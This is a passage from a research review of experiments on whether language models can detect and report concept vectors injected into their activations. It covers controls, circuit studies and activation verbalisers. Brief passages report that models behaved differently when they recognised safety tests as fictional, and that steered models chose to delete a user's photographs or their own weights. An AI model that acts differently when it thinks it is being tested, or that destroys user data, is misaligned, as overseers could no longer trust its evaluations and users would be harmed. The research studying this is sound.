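Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by asking questions that "yes" can't answer. In one test, the model saw ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", with a concept vector added only at the tokens of one of them. The experimenters started the model's answer for it, up to the words "It is located in SENTENCE", and took the number with the highest score as its choice. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In the other test, two sentences received injections of different strengths, and the model picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time.

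A shift towards yes can't help in either test, because the script already includes a yes or the question doesn't call for one. Raising the scores of all the numbers equally doesn't change their order. Becoming less confident doesn't help the model either, because it brings the scores closer together without favouring the right number.

The model could still have a favourite number, so the injection has to occur equally often in each place. With two sentences, let b be the model's fixed preference for answering "1", and d the effect of the difference in strength. Then

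score("1") − score("2") = b + d when the first sentence has the stronger injection,

score("1") − score("2") = b − d when the second one does.

Subtracting one from the other gives 2d and cancels the preference. Hahami and colleagues used matched pairs of trials for this reason. In the other test, they cycled the injection through the positions.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the injection might make a sentence stand out, so that the model would choose its number in answer to almost any question. To test this, one could inject the vector in the same way and ask the model to pick a sentence at random, as a counterpart to the factual control.

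Even a perfect score would provide no information about content, because the correct answer stays the same if the injected concept changes from bread to ocean at the same position. With ten equally common positions, 88% accuracy means the answers contain at least 2.4 of the possible 3.3 bits of information about where the injection is, but they may contain none about which concept was injected. The strength comparison has the same limitation.

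Both abilities worked only for injections in early layers. Hahami and colleagues suggest that attention needs enough later layers to carry a disturbance forward and turn it into a decision. In the first version of the paper, the strength categories worked better with injections in later layers, which is another reason to doubt that the categories measured the same ability.

### A loss of confidence

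*Introspection or entropy?* proposes that an injection weakens whatever preference the model had. In the simplest version, the injection multiplies ΔL by a factor between 0 and 1. If the factor is one half, a confident no at −8 becomes −4, which looks like a shift of 4 towards yes. A confident yes at 8 becomes 4, which looks like a shift of 4 towards no.

Asking questions whose normal answer is yes can distinguish this explanation from a general shift. The table shows how an injection should move the answer under each explanation, if the model leans towards the correct answer without an injection.

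| Explanation | "Did you detect an injected thought?" | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Was this a control trial?" | "Is the Earth round?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General shift towards yes | towards yes | towards yes | towards yes | towards yes |
| Loss of confidence | towards yes | towards yes | towards no | towards no |
| Detection | towards yes | no change | towards no | no change |

The results for the last two columns differed between models. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters moved towards "no" on both, as a loss of confidence would produce, while the smallest Gemma model moved towards "yes" on both. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model moved towards "no" on the facts but towards "yes" on the control question, which fits none of the three explanations. The pattern was clearer in the essay's plots of individual questions, where large preferences for either answer tended to shrink.

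On the original questions, the shift for detection exceeded the shift for facts by an average of only 0.013. But the difference ranged from +4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one, so the small average is poor evidence that no model detects anything. A positive difference in one model out of 14 isn't strong evidence of detection either.

A loss of confidence also can raise ΔL only to zero, so it can't push the probability of yes above one half. Qwen3-VL-8B claimed detection on 61.3% of trials in the experiment described earlier, so something else must have contributed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random vectors hardly raised the rate of yes answers, which counts against a general effect of disturbance, at least in their model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traced the process inside a Gemma model, concludes that a general bias towards yes is hard to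 reconcile with its findings.

Another experiment in the essay does test for content. The question named a concept, as in "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", and the injected vector stood either for that concept or for one of the five least similar to it. If the "yes" depended on content, it should have been more likely when the named and injected concepts matched, but none of the 14 models showed a significant difference. So even when these models react to an injection, their yes-or-no answers don't seem to depend on which concept was injected.

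### Changed activations or an odd prompt

The signal behind a "yes" could also be a reaction to anything irregular, including irregular text. Singh and colleagues tested this with a third kind of trial, the gaslight condition, in which they left the activations alone and put strange instructions in the prompt, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi".

The first test used Lindsey's two answer options, so the model could report only an injected thought or none. The table shows how often each of three models reported an injected thought.

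| Model | No intervention | Injection | Odd prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after an odd prompt as after an actual injection. Without the third column, it would look like a cautious but genuine detector of injections. The mistake is partly due to the choice of only two answers, since a model that detects the strange instructions can indicate this only by reporting an injected thought.

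Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer option for when the prompt had been manipulated. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered one version of the question as follows.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

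After an injection, the model was almost as likely to attribute the effect to the prompt as to an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably distinguish the two interventions and that their earlier success may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

The model reported some kind of intervention on 78% of injection trials but on only 45% of trials with an odd prompt. The odd instructions were in plain view, so recognising them took no introspection. A model that misses them more than half the time may be failing for reasons that have little to do with its access to its activations. The main Llama results also came from injections at layer 2 of 80, where an injection is more like a change to the input words than it would be deeper in the network. The experiment shows that these models' reports don't identify the source of a disturbance, but testing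 a model that handled the prompt trials well would better show whether a model's reports can do so.

### Predicting labels from one's own activations

Singh and colleagues also re-examined the experiments, described earlier, in which a model predicts labels computed from its own activations. In one of these experiments, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model reads short descriptions of behaviour, some of them immoral. The experimenters train a probe to separate moral from immoral behaviour, use it to score the model's activation for each description, and split the scores into two groups, which serve as the labels.

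A model can do well on this task without reading its activations, by inferring that the labels are about morality. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting probe still defines a direction, and the activations still determine each new label, but the sentence's meaning no longer predicts the label. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

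In another experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the labels describe how strongly a model's activations favour a fact it learned in training over a contradictory claim in the prompt. For a prompt that says the capital of France is Rome, for example, Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome". The classifier predicted one set of labels for Gemma with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma itself. So this task, too, can be done from the input words alone, though Gemma may have done it differently.

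Singh and colleagues say that in such tests, the label should share little mutual information with the input and a lot with the activation. By the theorem from Pimentel and colleagues, no experiment on ordinary text can strictly meet this requirement, because the sentence contains as much information about the label as the activation does.

Shuffling makes the information in the sentence hard to use, in Xu and colleagues' sense, without removing it. It may also make the task hard even for a reader with full access to the activations. An arbitrary direction among the smaller Llama model's 4,096 dimensions takes many examples to learn, and the model saw at most 499. Singh and colleagues got a similar result when they gave more examples to a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts. Training a probe on the activations with the same examples would show how much of the drop comes from the task's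 difficulty alone.

### Is noticing a change already introspection?

Injection does meet the requirement, because the text no longer determines the activations. Singh and colleagues argue that this still isn't enough for introspection. Everything a language model does is a computation on its activations. When it judges whether a film review is positive, its answer depends on an internal representation of sentiment, but nobody calls that introspection. Its answer could depend on an injected vector in the same way.

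In the strong sense, they say, introspection is a second-order process, which takes as input a representation of another of the system's computations. Evidence for such a process would include circuits separate from those of the first-order process and separate ways of failing. For example, a system whose first-order process fails gives a wrong answer, while one whose second-order process fails might give the right answer with misplaced confidence. Behaviour alone can't establish the difference between the two processes, so they ask for evidence about the mechanism.

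Lederman and Mahowald set a weaker requirement. They argue that a mechanism that detects an anomaly without identifying its content is consistent with leading theories of introspection in philosophy and psychology. On this view, noticing an internal change is itself a form of access. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a similar view of an experiment where models report the position of an injection while the visible text stays the same. It adopts Lindsey's requirement that a report come from a representation of the state and not from a direct translation of the state into words. It argues that this requirement doesn't rule out anomaly detection, which can be the first stage of such a process.

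Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Both sides can accept that a model has access to something internal if its answer changes when only its activations change. How broad that something is remains an empirical question. Singh and colleagues give the example of a signal that responds to the length of an activation and could be mistaken for a signal of tampering. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to test long activations without tampering and tampering that leaves the length unchanged. If the signal followed the length in both cases, the model would have partial access to its state, but that access would not be enough to support its report that someone had injected a thought.

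### Matching the disruption and hiding the state

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* combines several controls in one procedure. It alters part of a model's computation while the model works on an ordinary benchmark question, asks the model what changed, and compares the answer with three others.

- In a sham run, nothing changes, but the model gets the same question.
- In a random run, a meaningless vector disrupts the model's output about as much as the real intervention does.
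- In a text-only run, a copy of the model sees the visible output and nothing else.

The random runs go further than the usual comparison with random vectors of equal length. Lindsey's comparison of random and concept vectors showed that vectors of the same length can have very different effects. A model that detected only how disrupted its processing was could therefore detect concept vectors and miss random ones.

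Each control excludes a different explanation of a "yes" or of a correct prediction:

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Sham runs | The model always says yes |
| Factual questions during an injection, compared by score | The injection pushes every answer towards yes |
| Questions whose normal answer is yes | A loss of confidence passes for a shift towards yes |
| Choice of position or strength, with places balanced | Any bias towards yes, or a favourite number |
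| Odd prompts | The model reacts to any irregularity |
| Input-only classifiers and shuffled labels | The model predicts the label from the meaning of the text |
| Random vectors of equal length | The model reacts to the size of the change |
| Random vectors of equal impact | The model reacts to how much its output changes |
| Text-only runs | The model infers the change from its own words |

A model could pass every one of these with the same answer for bread and ocean.

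*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters and found no detection above chance, so there was no success for the controls to explain. Over 11,216 pairs of runs with real and sham interventions, the AUROC was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. The procedure would have registered a real ability, because a model trained to report such interventions answered correctly on all 100 real and all 100 sham runs.

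The study properly matched the impact of its random vectors in only one model. In a second model the random vectors were too disruptive, and in the other six the study matched only their length. The imperfect matching hardly affects the main result, but it would matter a great deal if a later model succeeded, because the random runs are there to prevent false successes and none of these models succeeded.

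The result also doesn't contradict the detection rates in earlier sections. Lederman and Mahowald used much larger models and searched for the layers and strengths that worked best. Hahami and colleagues' model succeeded at choosing a sentence, which a model can do even if it always gives the same answer to yes-or-no questions.

One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial but reported lower confidence after an intervention. Its confidence separated real from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. This could be a faint sign of access to its internal state, but the same drop would also be expected if interventions simply make a model less sure of everything. Confidence ratings for unrelated factual answers would help distinguish these explanations.

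### Injected pain states

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, applied the same controls to a state with more specific content. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Adding this direction to fine-tuned models made them far more likely to press a button described as deleting a user's photographs or the model's own weights. Ferrara asked whether models can report this state.

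He added the vector for pain, sadness or fear while Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters worked on neutral tasks. For comparison, he scaled random vectors to have the same impact as the pain vector. His measure of impact was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities P and its altered ones Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

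The sums run over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Averaged over 16 tasks, the random vectors matched the pain vector to within 3%.

After each task, the model chose between pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing, once with the vector restored over the earlier conversation and once with only the altered text. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models never named pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the other combination, Llama named pain on 4 of 120 trials with the vector and on 3 of the same 120 with the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter model never named it in 2,880 trials.

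Some results would have looked like detection without the text-only runs. After one strong fear injection, Llama reported a push without emotion on 15 of 120 trials, but it gave the same answer on 20 of 120 when it had only its own words as evidence. Llama showed the clearest excess for detection at the highest strength, where on 8 of 120 trials it signalled a change that it had not signalled from the text alone.

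### Asking changes the state

In those runs, the vector was absent while the model read the question and answered it. This matters because a question can change the state it asks about. Martorell and Bianchi read their four probes before and after asking a model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. The question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation without the question. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the score just as far.

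A one-standard-deviation increase in the probe's score before the question was associated with an average increase in the rating of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on which of the four states was measured. For the score after the question, the increase was 0.09 to 0.33. A rating may therefore depend on an internal state and still be a weak indicator of the state the experimenter wanted to measure.

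Ferrara repeated his test with the vector active throughout the question and answer. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain on at most 1.9% of trials. At higher strengths they named it more often, but they also attributed pain to a neutral passage by someone else about as often, so the vector was affecting their judgements of emotion in general. For sadness and fear, the models named the emotion more often when asked about themselves than when asked about the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 percentage points. These cases are the best candidates for a report that depends on the model's own state, although the two questions also differ in ways other than whom they are about.

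The lack of reports doesn't mean the state was absent or had no effect. A probe at the start of the answer separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs on 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness vector.

It is less certain that "pain" is the right name for the state. When Ferrara had models complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the vector led them to write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. The form did not offer guilt as an option, but a model that recognised guilt could have chosen sadness or a push without emotion. The models overwhelmingly chose nothing.

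Training could supply the missing reports. Ferrara trained small add-ons to the models' weights on conversations whose text was identical for every state, so that only the activations could reveal the answer. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models then named the state correctly on every task held out from training. But when he trained them on some states and tested them on others, they reported many of the new states as nothing and gave most of the rest the name of a similar state from training. Learning to identify particular states hadn't given them a general ability to detect that their activations had changed.

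## Circuit studies of detection and identification

Behavioural tests show that a model can detect an injected concept but fail to name it, but they do not identify which parts of the network are responsible for detection and which for naming. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues traced both inside a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They found that detection depends largely on a signal that many different concepts can trigger.

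### How a detector can discard content

A small extension of the two-number example shows how this could work. Suppose four features each respond to one direction: towards bread, away from bread, towards ocean, and away from ocean. Each feature is zero unless the activation extends in its own direction. A fifth feature, the gate, adds up the other four:

gate = max(0, 1 − sum of the four features)

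The network answers "no" as long as the gate is above 0.5.

| State | Vector | Active feature | Gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept | (0, 0) | none | 1 | no |
| Bread | (1, 0) | towards bread | 0 | yes |
| Bread, reversed | (−1, 0) | away from bread | 0 | yes |
| Ocean | (0, 1) | towards ocean | 0 | yes |
| Weak bread | (0.3, 0) | towards bread | 0.7 | no |

The four features distinguish bread from ocean, but the gate is 0 for both. By the data processing inequality, nothing that reads only the gate can distinguish them. The activation still contains the information, and a separate pathway could use it to produce the name.

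This detector is also selective. A concept along a third dimension, with no feature of its own, would leave the gate at 1 and go undetected. So a detector can respond to only some concepts and still produce the same output for all the ones it detects.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62, and the model detected them on 38.2% of trials on average. To study the later layers, they used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break an MLP's computation into many features. Changing a feature's activation from F to T adds (T − F)d to the MLP's output, where d is the feature's direction.

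They first looked for features that push the model towards "no" just before it answers, and selected the 200 strongest as gates. Many of these gates become less active when the experimenter injects a concept vector or its reverse. The strongest gate, in layer 45, also responds to ordinary text that leads up to an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

They then looked for features that could turn the gates down. These features, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and their directions oppose the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, most concentrated in layer 38, right after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite" and one for astronomy that responds to "constellations". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions and are active for several unrelated concepts.

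The proposed sequence has four steps.

1. The injected vector activates a set of evidence carriers, which differs between concepts.
2. The carriers suppress a shared set of gates.
3. With the gates suppressed, the push towards "no" weakens.
4. The model answers "yes".

To test the second step, Macar and colleagues reset the carriers to the values they have without an injection. Across six example concepts, the strongest gate's activation rose from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. They also reset each group of features on injection trials and measured detection and naming. To measure naming, they wrote the "yes" for the model, as described earlier.

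| Features reset | Number | Detection before | Detection after | Correct naming before | Correct naming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | up to 200 | 39.5% | 10.1% | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers | about 441,000 | 38.6% | 13.8% | 57.7% | 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removes about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. Resetting the carriers removes a third of the correct names, as expected if some carriers contain information about the concept that the gates mostly lose.

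In the opposite test, copying the gates' values from an injection trial into a trial without an injection produced a detection rate of at most 25.1%. The same test with all the carriers reached only about 10.5%. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but don't account for all of it. The 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no measurable effect in either test, which suggests that detection works mainly by removing a "no".

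A yes-or-no answer can't identify one of 500 concepts, but it does depend partly on the concept. The model detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, so a "yes" is some evidence for trees over monuments. The 200 gates together could contain more information about the concept than the answer does. Training a probe to identify the concept from their activations alone would show how much.

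### Testing for a single "yes" direction

A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. To test it, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the candidate direction and split every concept vector v into two parts:

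v = (v·d)d + residual

The experiment split each concept's vector into its projection along a candidate direction d, scaled to length 1, and the residual. It then replaced one of these parts with the matching part from a random concept in the other group. If only d mattered, swapping the projections would exchange the two groups' detection rates, and swapping the residuals would leave the rates unchanged.

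| Concepts | Original vector | Projection swapped | Residual swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap covers only about 40% to 50% of the distance between the groups, so both the projection and the residual matter. In a repeat of the test with the direction that best predicts detection rates, the residual mattered more than the projection. Swapping the residual lowered detection of the first group from 65.3% to 31.6%, while swapping the projection lowered it to 49.6%.

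These results rule out a single direction, but several directions could each push the model towards "yes". Macar and colleagues addressed this possibility by taking pairs of concepts, A and B, and injecting A − B and then B − A. If the push towards "yes" were linear, a vector that increased it would decrease it when reversed. The model detected both directions for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, and for 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts. The toy gate behaves this way too, because bread and reversed bread activate different features that both suppress the gate.

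The swaps and the reversed vectors are good evidence against a linear push towards "yes". The evidence against a general weakening of "no" is less clear, because the gates respond to ordinary text about refusing and denying as well as to the question about injected thoughts. If an injection also suppresses the gates while the model answers unrelated factual questions, the mechanism would resemble the loss of confidence described earlier. Measuring the gates during such questions would help settle this.

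### Where the name comes from

Detection depends most on the MLP in layer 45. When Macar and colleagues replaced its output with the average it produces without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any single component. It was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injection trial into a trial without one. Removing the injection's effect from a whole layer of attention made little difference.

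Detection is highest when the injection is in the middle layers, while naming after a prewritten "yes" improves as the injection moves towards the last layers. An injection near the output can make the right word more likely without passing through the layers that detection needs. Across concepts, detection and naming are positively correlated only for injections in the middle and late layers.

The mechanisms for detection and naming overlap to some extent. With the injection at layer 37, the model named the concept on 46.9% of detected trials for concepts it rarely detected, and on 66.1% for concepts it detected at least 90% of the time. Resetting the gates also reduced naming slightly. The evidence for separate mechanisms is good, but it is indirect for naming. The study traces a circuit for detection but infers a separate route for naming mainly from what survives when the detection circuit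 is disrupted.

### Lowering the reporting threshold

A model might have good internal evidence of an injection and still rarely report it. In a simplified account, the evidence on each trial is a number that averages 0 without an injection and 5 with one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model reports an injection if the number exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
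|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 38.2% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 0.13% |

The evidence is equally good in both rows. If the evidence averaged only 1 with an injection, raising detection from 38% to 98% would also raise the false-positive rate from about 10% to 84%. So a large gain in detection with few extra false positives suggests the evidence was already present and the threshold was too high.

Macar and colleagues obtained such a gain by training a bias vector and adding the same vector to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts so that the model would report detecting a thought about the correct word when there was an injection and say no when there wasn't. On 100 other concepts, adding the vector at layer 29 raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with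 no false positives.

Because the vector is the same on every trial, it carries no information about whether anything was injected, or what. The rest of the network must already supply that information. The original detection rate was therefore a poor measure of what the model could detect, since it also depended on how readily the model answered yes.

The threshold explains only part of the effect. Correct naming also rose by 21.9 points after a prewritten "yes", where the threshold plays no part. The training examples contained the right names, so the vector may have learned to improve naming as well. With the vector in place, the strongest gate became less important and the last few layers more important, which suggests that the vector partly bypasses the original circuit.

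The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. When the experimenters wrote part of the model's reply for it, the model with the bias vector recognised that text as not its own on only 16.1% of trials, down from 36.3%. It also became less likely to mention, in its written reasoning, hints that had changed its answers. Macar and colleagues suggest that training on short, confident answers caused this, since the model's replies became about half as long on these tasks.

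They got a similar result by removing the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. At a lower injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate of both detecting and correctly naming the injection rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, but the share of detections that included the correct name fell from about 43% to 38%.

Gemma can also depart from its default "no" without an injection. The false-positive rate of zero applies to prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", but when the number was 30, Gemma reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples.

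### The training stage that produces the ability

In the base version of Gemma, which was trained only to predict text, claims of detecting an injected thought are about as common with an injection (roughly 40%) as without one (42.3%). The base model's strongest gate also responds much less to injections than the later version's does. The transcoders used for this comparison were trained on the later version, so they may describe the base model less accurately. But replacing the outputs of whole MLPs, which requires no transcoder, also revealed no layer in the base model that mattered for detection.

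To find when in training the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters. After pretraining the model, its developers trained it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Macar and colleagues also ran their own variants of this training on 5,000 such pairs, starting from the supervised version.

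| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Official supervised version | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| The same, with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| The same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 | 4.6% |

A negative difference means the model claims to detect thoughts more often when there are none. Only training on correctly labelled comparison pairs produced a clearly positive difference. Pairs about a single subject other than introspection, such as code or mathematics, were enough for at least a small effect.

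DPO seems to help mainly by preventing false claims. Compared with imitating the preferred answers, it improved the difference by about 28 points but the rate of correct naming by only 2.4 points. This fits the account in which the gates supply a "no" that the model gives unless something suppresses it. DPO alone may not be enough, though. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the base version of Gemma, the best difference was 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's fully trained version.

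### Detecting whether and where

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for a circuit in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten labelled words. They injected a concept vector at one word or left the activations alone, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text. The models located 44% to 66% of injections on average, against 10% for choosing a position at random.

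Zou, Sun and colleagues then trained a selection procedure to find the 32 attention heads in the middle layers that most affect whether the model reports any position. These "gate heads" make up 3% to 4% of each model's total. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position the model reports. The table shows how often each model answered "none".

| Condition | Qwen, 4 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 12 billion |
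|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injection, gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Injection, gate heads reset, router heads from an injection run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

The procedure selected the gate heads for this effect, so finding some of it is unsurprising. But the results come from words and concepts that weren't used to select the heads, and heads selected with one set of labels also worked with five others.

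In another test, the gate heads received their values from an injection at one position, and the router heads received theirs from an injection at a different position. The models named the injection position used for the router heads on 38% to 40% of trials and the one used for the gate heads on 3% to 5%. So detecting an injection and locating it depend largely on different heads, and neither identifies the injected concept.

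### A test for direct translation

Zou, Sun and colleagues argue that the last row of the table is evidence against the models translating the state directly into words. Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes such direct translation. If a disturbance at position 6 led straight to the answer "6", giving the router heads information about the position should be enough to produce a report. But with the gate heads reset, the models still mostly answered "none".

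They describe this evidence as indirect, and it rules out only the simplest form of translation. A direct pathway from position to answer, with a separate switch that can block it, would produce the same result. The switch could be a general preference for answering "none" over a number, with no representation of the model's own state. Testing the gate heads on an ordinary search task with the same labels and "none" option would show whether they have a more general role.

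Zou, Sun and colleagues also conclude that the mechanism responds to what was injected, not merely to the presence of something. Random vectors of the same length didn't raise the rate of position reports above the rate without an injection, which is evidence against a detector that responds to any large disturbance. However, the concept vectors were the 300 that worked best in a search through the models' English vocabulary, while the random vectors weren't selected. Concepts that ranked low in the search did much worse, with success rates of 1.7% to 21%.

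Even with a fairer comparison, responding only to certain vectors wouldn't amount to identification, as the toy detector shows.

### How far the two circuits agree

In both studies, a mechanism keeps the answer at "no" or "none" until an injection changes it, and the direction of the injected vector matters more than its size. Macar and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.151) between a concept vector's length and its detection rate. In Zou, Sun and colleagues' models, the changes that the gate heads read were only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for easily located concepts as for others, but the heads' queries, which determine what they attend to, picked up 1.20 to 1.80 times as much of the change for the easily located concepts.

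Macar and colleagues found that MLPs matter and attention hardly does, whereas Zou, Sun and colleagues found the effect in attention heads. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. In Zou, Sun and colleagues' ten-word task, the injection affects one earlier word, and only attention can carry information from there to the end of the prompt. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the vector is also present where the answer begins, so an MLP can respond to it without attention. Zou, Sun and colleagues didn't study what MLPs do in their task.

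The two studies also use the word "gate" slightly differently. The gate features are active by default, and an injection turns them down. The gate heads carry information about an injection to the end of the prompt, so they function more like evidence carriers. They might suppress gate features like those in the larger Gemma model, but neither study establishes this.

Zou, Sun and colleagues also object that transcoders only approximate a model, so the features may not match its real computation. Their method uses the model's actual heads, but they inject vectors early in the network (at the first or fourth layer), where an injection resembles a change to the input word. To check this, they replaced a word in the list with the concept's name and injected nothing. The models located the replacement on at most 11% of trials, so an out-of-place word alone doesn't explain the result.

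### Representations that a model can put into words

A model may also fail to name a state because the state isn't in a form the model can express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding the representations that a model can readily express. Gupta and Tembey used it in one of the prompt-injection detectors described earlier.

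The method estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, at that point or later. For each layer ℓ, it averages the effect on the last layer's activations over 1,000 prompts and many token positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then converting the result to token scores as the model normally does gives a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one prompt.

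Each token has its own J-lens vector, and Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few of these vectors with positive weights. They report that most of a model's features lie outside it. A model with its J-space suppressed can still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, which makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

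If this account is right, a state can affect a model's behaviour without being available for report. But ease of expression doesn't seem to explain why some injections are easier to detect. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each concept vector promoted the concept's own name. This predicted detection less well (rank correlation 0.367) than the candidate direction from their swap experiment did (0.607). Turning the vectors of rarely detected concepts towards the model's output words didn't increase detection either. Their measure of name promotion applied the output conversion directly at layer 37, which can give inaccurate results for earlier layers. Repeating the comparison with the J-lens would be a better test.

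The J-lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also produces a ranked list for any activation, even a random one, so the top word alone doesn't show that the model represents that concept.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. During some safety tests, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as signs that the model recognised it was being tested. When they removed the corresponding representations, the model showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before, which suggests that the representations influenced its behaviour. But "fictional" also appeared when a model was playing a character, so the word alone doesn't show whether a model has recognised a test or a story.

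## Systems that describe activations in words

A verbaliser describes an activation in whole sentences, which can express far more than a score or the single words that the J-lens returns. But a verbaliser is a language model, so it can write a plausible and specific sentence even when it has extracted only general information from the activation.

### Training on questions and answers

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a verbaliser to answer questions about activations, using examples where the researchers already know the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one training example. A user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The verbaliser receives activations from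 this conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

Karvonen and colleagues train Activation Oracles on additional tasks, such as classifying a text or predicting the words around an activation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) build their oracle from a copy of the model under study, with a small trainable add-on to its weights. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each token of the studied text, and they add each token's activation to the oracle's own activation at its placeholder. A user can then ask the oracle any question, such as what the secret word is.

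The question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed their scores by up to 10 points. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Training on reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, needs no questions. It consists of a verbaliser and a second model, the reconstructor.

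1. The verbaliser receives one activation h, scaled to length 1, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with a small squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce that error.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer where the activations come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because the verbaliser wrote nonsense without this step.

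They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

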